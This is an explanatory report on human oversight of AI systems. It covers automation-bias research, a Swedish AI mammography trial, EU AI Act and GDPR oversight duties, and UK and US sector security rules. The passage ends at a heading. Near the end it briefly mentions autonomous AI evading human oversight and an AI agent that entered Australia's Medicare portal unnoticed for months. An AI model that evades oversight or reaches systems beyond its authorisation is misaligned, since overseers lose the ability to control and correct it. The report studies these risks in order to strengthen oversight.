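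*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a medical trial in which physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and physicians without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than when physicians could use it and made the final diagnosis.

A control room operator who wrongly reroutes a train or switches a power line changes the system at once, whereas a clerk who wrongly holds a payment causes a delay that somebody can undo. Suppose automation makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. An operator corrects 12 of those but also turns 2% of the 980 good decisions into bad ones. The number of bad decisions rises from 20 to about 28, even though the operator catches 60% of the errors.

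In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had expert participants manage simulated rail traffic with three levels of automation. At the highest level, software set the trains' routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between them. Performance varied least between participants at this level, and they reported the lowest workload, even during disruptions. In another simulation, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people performed better with automated aids than with manual control. Neither comparison isolates the harm done by an unnecessary intervention, so they support the argument only indirectly. Balfe and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which automation improved air-traffic controllers' performance only when it identified every conflict between aircraft.

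The case against adding a person has probably grown stronger since the pooled experiments were published, between January 2020 and June 2023. Adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people, and AI systems have since improved so much that they now outperform people on more tasks. But in over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the average is weak evidence about people who check independently or can only stop an action. The average also measures general performance, while a bank may reasonably accept many small delays to prevent one enormous mistaken payment.

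People might also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the pooled result and found that most gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Providing explanations along with feedback on the outcome was associated with gains over the better of the person or the AI alone, while providing explanations without feedback was associated with losses. These comparisons are between different studies, so feedback may not be the cause. People are still hard to replace in some work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that teams assessing whether social science research could be reproduced did worse when AI led than when it assisted.

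### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for replacing part of a human check comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It was therefore both an adviser and a filter, but the filter only determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination.

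Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's main result in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers had randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI group or to standard double reading. They then counted interval cancers, which include those that screening missed:

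| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial was designed to show that using AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant.

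These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI generally makes checkers worse. In terms of the earlier calculation, the radiologists and the software seem to have missed different cancers often enough that the software more than made up for the lost second reading. The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks on the images from that of the risk scores.

Several features made it reasonably safe to try this on real patients. A radiologist still read every woman's examination, so a low score from the software could not clear her by itself, and two radiologists read the riskiest examinations. The standard process ran alongside the new one, so a change in the patients or the equipment would affect both groups. The researchers also checked for harm before the trial ended. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, and the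 false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Most importantly, missed cancers tend to be discovered later, so researchers could follow the women for two years, count the cancers that both the radiologists and the software had missed, and compare that count with a limit they had set in advance.

MASAI did not test screening without radiologists. It also did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer, so some of the additional cancers may not have been worth finding. Its 20-month recruitment period was too short to reveal a slow loss of skill among the radiologists. The trial also did not address the legal question of whether equal performance can justify an exemption.

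A bank could copy much of the design. It could randomly split its payments between one approver with AI and two approvers without it, keep two approvers for the riskiest payments in both groups, and wait for suppliers' complaints and account reconciliations to reveal the errors the approvers missed. This would work less well where errors stay hidden, as when someone is wrongly refused a benefit and never appeals. Errors involving AI have stayed hidden in hospitals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning system that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. They found that it separated patients with sepsis from those without it only moderately better than chance, which routine use had not revealed.

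## Laws that require a person to oversee AI

European law requires a human check on some automated processes, and replacing ordinary software with AI can add duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone, whether or not it uses AI. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

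High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act). They also include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as marking exams, choosing job candidates, scoring loan applicants, granting benefits and running the electricity supply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Software that pays suppliers' invoices would normally fall outside both groups.

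The bank can't avoid the high-risk label by having a loan officer make the final decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The Act does exempt some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including certain systems that examine a decision a person has already made, subject to "proper human review". The system's supplier judges for itself whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can undermine the review this exemption depends on. The Act's provision on automation bias also doesn't apply to exempt systems.

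### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the customer to put in place, or both. The official text (European Commission, *Article 14*) lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

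Under clause (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For example, a loan officer might need to know that the training data contained few self-employed applicants. Monitoring also includes noticing when a system gets worse. In the heart-sound trial, only six of the 48 participants mentioned such a decline without prompting.

Under clause (b), they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much. When Skitka told students about an aid's two typical errors, they followed fewer of its wrong instructions but missed just as many events that it failed to announce.

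Clause (c) requires that people can interpret the output correctly. A loan score of 80, for example, might mean an 80% chance of repayment or that the applicant ranks above 80% of others. Explanations can help, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation.

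Under clause (d), people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. Clause (e) also requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Stopping a loan-scoring system only delays some applications, but a system that controls a ventilator needs a fallback that keeps the patient breathing.

These clauses cover noticing, judging and intervening, but they barely cover correction beyond the power to reverse an output. They also set no minimum catch rate, so a system could offer all five abilities while the people overseeing it missed most of its errors. A regulator would then have to argue, without a figure in the Act to cite, that the oversight was not "effective".

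Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate verification matters because Skitka's two-person crews, who worked side by side, did no better than individuals. The EDPS likewise distinguishes a second person who reviews the first one's decision from two people who judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Judging at the same time keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are some of the authorities most likely to use the technology.

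### What the organisation using the system owes

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell loan applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and tell its own workers before it uses such a system in their workplace.

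| | Provider must | Deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | Make limitations and anomalies visible, and enable awareness of automation bias | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Judging outputs | Make outputs possible to interpret | Choose competent people, and train and support them |
| Intervening | Provide ways to override and stop the system | Give those people authority, and suspend the system if it may present a risk covered by the Act |

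If a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but this doesn't satisfy the duty to assign competent people.

Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload. A bank that gave a trained loan officer ten seconds per application might claim it had met the competence and authority requirement, but it would struggle to show it had given the "necessary support". Neither article imposes a duty on the loan officer personally.

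### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier. Lawmakers said they did this mainly because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies.

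| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Tell people about certain uses of AI and label AI-generated content (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
| Human oversight, for the uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
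| Human oversight, for the products in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight, for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Human oversight, for other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

The rule in the last row could leave many systems outside the oversight requirements for years. If a company first sells a loan-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to it. Nor will they apply to a private bank that buys another copy in 2029, because the date that counts is when the first unit of that model reached the market. Companies update AI systems often, so a lot will depend on which updates count as significant.

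The literacy duty is the most relevant to checkers today, but lawmakers weakened it in the Omnibus to reduce the burden on smaller companies. The original Article 4 obliged organisations to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. The new version requires them only to take measures to support staff in learning, and they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A bank could therefore comply by offering a suitable course, even if its loan officers still couldn't recognise the system's typical mistakes.

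Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the duties to inform people apply whether or not a system is high-risk. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August, but a July article in Data Protection Report (2026) noted that, in practice, enforcement has to wait until each country has set up its authority.

The standards are also still being developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14.

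### Decisions by computer alone under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

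Because of the word "solely", Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer really makes the decision. This gives a bank a reason to put someone in the process whether or not that person catches any errors. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An officer who sees only the score and routinely confirms it doesn't meet this standard.

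The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked the agency how it had reached the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score worked.

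Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the ruling that complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. A provider could make loan officers aware of automation bias, and a bank could train them and give them full authority, but the score could still determine the outcome in practice. They add that it remains unclear how much human involvement Article 22 requires, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person made the decision.

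A high rate of agreement with a system, like a high rate of overridden alarms, proves little on its own about how well people are overseeing it. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The police may have approved the recommendations uncritically, or the system may usually be right. To find out which, an auditor would have to examine the cases where it was wrong. In the meantime, the EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system, as a precaution, as though it were deciding by itself.

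### The British rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make significant decisions by computer alone if they provide safeguards. They must inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and arrange human intervention for anyone who asks. Tighter restrictions, similar to the old ones, still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

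The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The EU has left this mainly to guidelines and the courts.

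In practice, this difference lets a British bank move the human check on an ordinary loan from before the decision to after it. Suppose the bank's system wrongly refuses 50 applicants, one in five of them asks for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see. Reviewers then see ten of the 50 cases and correct eight, so the check corrects only 16% of the wrong refusals. Applicants whom the system wrongly approves have little reason to ask for a review, so the check will rarely find those errors. EU banks that rely on the contract or consent exception face the same problem.

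### A duty to be aware of bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, which mentions automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know. They doubt that it places the duty on the right party. Automation bias depends partly on screen design and the wording of instructions, which the provider controls, and partly on workload, training, fatigue and accountability, which the deployer controls. Yet Article 14 addresses only the provider, because the Act is modelled on product safety law, which regulates manufacturers. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should nevertheless read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible for the causes within their control.

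Laux and Ruschemeier also expect providers to treat the clause on automation bias as a duty to display a warning. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nothing doesn't meet that requirement. But a provider that takes the duty seriously might design the system to cast so much doubt on its own outputs that staff reject too many correct ones. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the applicants, while the provider could point to its efforts against automation bias. The Act has no matching clause on algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines.

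Proving a breach would be difficult, since awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong approval is weak evidence of it. Suppose a careful officer misses 20% of errors and a biased one misses 60%. The biased officer is three times as likely to miss any given error, but about 46 times as likely to miss exactly six out of ten. A court, however, usually examines one decision or a few. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-creating the conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much, so courts would have to rely on expert witnesses. An expert could examine the training material, for example, or use the time stamps in the logs to work out that an officer who approved 500 applications in an hour spent an average of about seven seconds on each.

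Sometimes people can't agree on which decisions were wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a hiring system's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's and the promise is broken. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. Without an agreed right answer, a court can't easily say that the person overseeing the system was biased towards a wrong one.

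Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the forthcoming standards bind deployers as well as providers and refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Ideally, organisations would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require everywhere. A checklist reviewed by psychologists would be cheaper, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance methods can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. A duty to measure the catch rate would avoid some of these problems, at least for plain inaccuracies, because a regulator could act on a poor result without proving whether bias, boredom or lack of time had caused it.

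### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American researcher Ben Green, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they give false reassurance because they rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't provide. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when it goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the system goes into use.

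The EDPS shares much of this concern. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its suppliers assumed doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge the system. The paper calls for public evaluation and approval before deployment, and bans on systems that violate fundamental rights.

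Article 14 of the AI Act describes human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include rules on data quality, accuracy and risk management. Defenders of the Act can therefore reply to Green, at least in principle, that it doesn't offer oversight as a substitute for a sound system. But neither Article 14 nor those other requirements apply yet, so an organisation's human reviewer may be its only safeguard in December 2026.

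Green's claim about people's abilities may also be too broad. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with AI found a larger share of cancers than two radiologists without it. Review can work when the reviewer has the evidence, the skill and the time. This weakens the case for rejecting all oversight rules, but it strengthens Green's demand for evidence about each process, since a good result in mammography is little evidence that review would work in a benefits office.

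The four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS adopts help explain why results differ. Articles 14 and 26 cover the means of overriding a system and access to information fairly well. They partly secure the freedom to override by requiring that overseers have authority, but they do not address overseers' intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the notices, but management rewarded them for volume, and many processed notices without a proper review.

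Laux has proposed a different reply, which the EDPS also describes. Under what he calls institutionalised distrust, organisations should assume that the people who oversee AI will sometimes be biased, careless or self-interested. An organisation would have to justify using the system, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions and give each oversight body a narrow mandate. It would also have to publish tests of how well the oversight works, and people harmed by a decision could challenge it in court.

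These measures may fail if everyone in the organisation shares the same priorities. The EDPS cites a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Replacing one such overseer with another would change little, which is a reason to have outsiders run the tests.

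Such a test needs roughly 60 known errors to measure a catch rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way. A bank that handles thousands of loan applications could mix that many test cases into its normal work over a few months, but a small public office that decides a few dozen cases a year would have to pool its results with other offices that use the same system and review cases in the same way.

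## How existing security rules apply once AI is in the process

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act won't apply before December 2027, but a hospital, bank or power company that adopts AI already has to follow the binding security and safety rules of its industry. Most of these rules apply because of the data an organisation holds, the systems it runs or the services it provides, regardless of the technology it uses. For example, a hospital must protect a patient's record whether staff read it themselves, keep it in a spreadsheet or process it with a language model.

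Replacing ordinary software with AI therefore leaves most existing duties in place. Three of the four sets of rules below are binding, while the US guidance for banks is not:

| Rules | What brings a process under them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | Electronic records about identifiable patients, held by health providers, insurers or their suppliers | Binding since 2005 |
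| DORA (EU finance) | Information technology that a financial firm uses | Binding since January 2025 |
| Model-risk guidance (US banks) | Models that a bank relies on | New version since April 2026, not binding |
| NERC's critical infrastructure standards (North American electricity) | Computers whose failure or misuse could disturb the grid | Binding, with some new versions in 2026 |

The binding rules deal mainly with intruders, tampering and breakdowns. They offer much less protection against unintentional errors, such as a wrong figure that an AI system produces and a checker approves.

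### Health records

Suppose a US hospital has a language model draft discharge summaries from patients' records. Under the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the hospital must analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of those records, and must re-evaluate its safeguards when its operations change. It also has to control which people and programs can open the records, and log activity in the systems that hold them. If an outside company runs the model, that company becomes a "business associate", so it needs a contract with the hospital and must follow the Security Rule itself.

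The HIPAA Security Rule doesn't mention AI, but it already covers the hospital's language model. In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version, which would require an inventory of technology, including AI software that handles patient data. The existing rule stays in force until a final version replaces it. The department also said that HIPAA already protects patient data that a hospital uses to train AI.

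Existing rules leave a gap that depends on who holds the data. HIPAA usually doesn't protect test results that a patient pastes into a public chatbot, because the company behind the chatbot isn't working for a hospital or insurer.

Another gap in the Security Rule concerns mistakes. The rule treats data as having integrity if they have not been "altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". Suppose the model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary and a doctor signs it. The patient is now in danger, but the hospital may have complied fully with the rule, because nobody broke in and the model was authorised to write the summary. Malpractice law may still apply, but it imposes a different duty and usually comes into play after the harm.

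### Banks in the EU and the United States

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates information technology at banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms, and has no separate rules for AI. If a bank in Frankfurt starts using an outside company's language model to read loan applications, it has to add the model to its records of technology assets, then test and approve the change before using it. It must also enter the supplier in a register of technology contracts. The contract has to state where the supplier processes the data and oblige it to help when an incident occurs. If the model supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with DORA, even when the supplier causes the problem.

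Under DORA, a bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But DORA's general definition of an incident requires an event that compromises the security of a network or information system. A model that misreads the incomes of self-employed applicants for six months may never meet that definition, because the system's security was not compromised. The definition for payments is wider and includes unplanned events that damage payment data or services, whether or not technology caused them. The bank might therefore have to report a large batch of payments that AI sent to the wrong accounts, but not a batch of loans that AI wrongly refused.

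US regulators have guidance aimed at silent errors of this kind. They call the danger model risk, meaning the harm that can follow when a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 and a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

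Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the new guidance covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI (which produces text, images or code) or agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the regulators' reason, which is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has federal guidance on managing errors when it scores borrowers with a conventional model, but not when it has a language model read the same borrowers' tax returns, although a mistake by either model could lead the bank to wrongly refuse a loan.

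The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will if they link poor risk management to unsafe practices or a breach of law. Leaving language models out therefore deprives banks of a benchmark but doesn't release them from any law, including the federal rules on protecting customers' information. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes the guidance's instruction that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. In April the regulators said they would ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

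The lack of a benchmark still matters to checkers, because a bank now has to design its own check for the systems whose errors are hardest to see.

### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They govern, for example, who can access a power company's critical computers and how the company approves changes to them. A contributor to Energy Central observes that NERC drafted almost all of the standards before generative AI became important, and that they contain nothing for or against it. Schlottmann argues in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI changes how power companies can support and document their compliance, but not their basic obligations.

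The standards' main test for treating a computer as critical is whether its failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that adjusts a large generator's output would probably meet that test, while one that advises planners a month ahead probably wouldn't.

Some of the standards changed in 2026. CIP-003-9, which applies to less critical sites, took effect on 1 April. It expands the duties for those sites, with a focus on suppliers' remote access, according to ReliaMag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities*. In March, FERC approved 11 standards modified to allow for virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual ones (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). FERC also ordered NERC to write criteria for cases in which a company claims that a system can't meet a requirement.

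The main gap is that the standards largely assume equipment that a power company can locate, lock up and inspect, while many AI models run in a supplier's data centre. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of standards for cloud and other third-party environments. For now, a company that wants a cloud-based model to help control the grid must prove that it complies with rules poorly suited to the cloud.

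### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and signals. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on adding AI to it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) was a partner. One of the main recommendations is that operators add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

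According to the guidance, operators "must" take account of existing cybersecurity requirements and critical infrastructure regulations when they add AI. This "must" has no legal force of its own, because a disclaimer at the end states that every action in the document is voluntary and that the document doesn't override existing legal obligations. A power company can therefore ignore the guidance without breaking the law, but it still has to comply with NERC's standards.

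The agencies also warn that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing a dam or a chemical plant from injuring people. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can give operators invented information. They are less concerned about predictive models, which are already used close to the equipment, for instance to spot unusual readings. They say language models are typically used in the business offices, on data exported from the plant.

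Language models have improved considerably since December 2025, which weakens the reliability argument. But the agencies also raise problems that better answers don't solve. A model's decision can be hard to explain to an auditor, and a model may respond too slowly for equipment that needs a command at an exact moment. AI may also fail to meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

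The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." This rules out blaming the machine but doesn't settle which person is responsible. The operator on shift, the engineer who approved the AI system and the manager who set staffing levels could all have contributed to an accident. The agencies therefore recommend that companies define everyone's role in advance. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment without it. Operators in that position lack the means to carry out their responsibility for safety.

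The recommended human check depends on what the AI can do. If it only gives advice, the agencies suggest sending its recommendations through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it.

### An AI that recommends generator maintenance

The guidance describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance and hopes to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. In a hypothetical application at a 600-megawatt power plant, sensors record the generator's temperature and vibration, a supplier's AI system analyses the readings and recommends repairs, and a maintenance engineer decides whether to carry them out.

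| | Before AI | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Generator, sensors and control computers | The model, its version, where it runs and anything that relies on its output |
| Access | Accounts for engineers and operators | A separate account for the AI, which can read sensor data but can't change settings |
| Logging | Logins and control commands | Every recommendation, with its time and the data behind it |
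| Change approval | Changes to equipment, software and the maintenance schedule | AI recommendations and new versions of the model |
| Supplier contract | Repairs, parts and software fixes | Where the data go, whether the supplier may train on them, warnings about bad advice and the right to switch AI features off |
| Incident plan | Equipment failures and cyberattacks | Wrong or manipulated recommendations, and how to work without the AI |

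The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI rather than give the AI a permanent connection into the plant. With this setup, an attacker who takes over the supplier's system can send bad advice but can't operate the generator. If the supplier needs access to the plant, CIP-003-9 requires the plant to have a method of detecting it and cutting it off.

Suppose the AI recommends postponing a bearing inspection from April to July. The engineer handles this like any other request to change the schedule and first measures the vibration with a separate instrument. The reading is higher than it should be. The engineer then checks the log and finds that the supplier installed a new version of the model two days earlier, and that the advice for 12 other machines changed on the same day. Because of the log, the company can put all 13 recommendations on hold and call the supplier, instead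 of rejecting only the one the engineer checked.

A plant's change procedure normally starts when somebody alters the plant's own equipment. A supplier can retrain an AI model in its data centre without touching anything at the plant, so the company running the plant won't know to test the new version unless the contract requires the supplier to announce it.

The agencies also want operators to know the ratio of false alarms to real ones. Suppose the company has 20 generators and the AI assesses each one daily. Five develop a serious fault during the year, and the AI warns of four. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the year's roughly 7,000 assessments of healthy generators, the engineers get about 70 false alarms and four real ones, which can cause alarm fatigue.

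The fictional company's own list names premature replacement of equipment as the risk of a bad prediction, but it is weaker on missed failures, which can be much worse. The company's targets could also be misleading, because downtime and maintenance costs both fall in the short run if the AI recommends fewer inspections. The company may not discover the mistake until a generator breaks. Counting the faults that both the AI and the engineer missed would be a better test.

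NERC's standards require surprisingly little of this. A plant below 1,500 megawatts is usually classed as low-impact, which carries fewer requirements, and advice about next month's repairs can't disturb the grid within 15 minutes. The standards still cover the generator's control computers and any connection between them and the supplier. If the company later lets the AI adjust the generator directly, the standards will probably cover the AI too, even if the software is the same.

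### British plans for AI incidents

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which isn't law yet, would update the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require regulated organisations to send a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. They would have to report some security incidents even if the service kept running.

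A general report of this kind might tell a regulator that a water company's pumps had stopped, but not that an AI system had stopped them. If the same model then failed at another company, nobody would connect the two failures. In February 2026 the opposition politician Ben Spencer proposed that reports identify new kinds of failure involving machine learning, including failures that someone had kept from causing harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

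The government took up a similar idea. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that the government wanted to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control, in which autonomous AI evades human oversight. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so companies don't yet know exactly what they would have to do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that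 the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

Near misses are especially useful for judging a human check, because many of them are errors that a checker caught. If a hospital records 30 AI errors that staff stopped and ten that reached patients, its staff caught 75% of the errors it knows about. The true catch rate is probably lower, since some errors that reached patients will have gone unnoticed, but a hospital that reports only harm can't estimate the rate.

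A 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't help with unnoticed errors either, because the 24 hours start only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who gave the example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to come to light. She argued that mandatory reporting will have an impact only if organisations can see what their agents are doing in real time.

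### Faster patching in British finance

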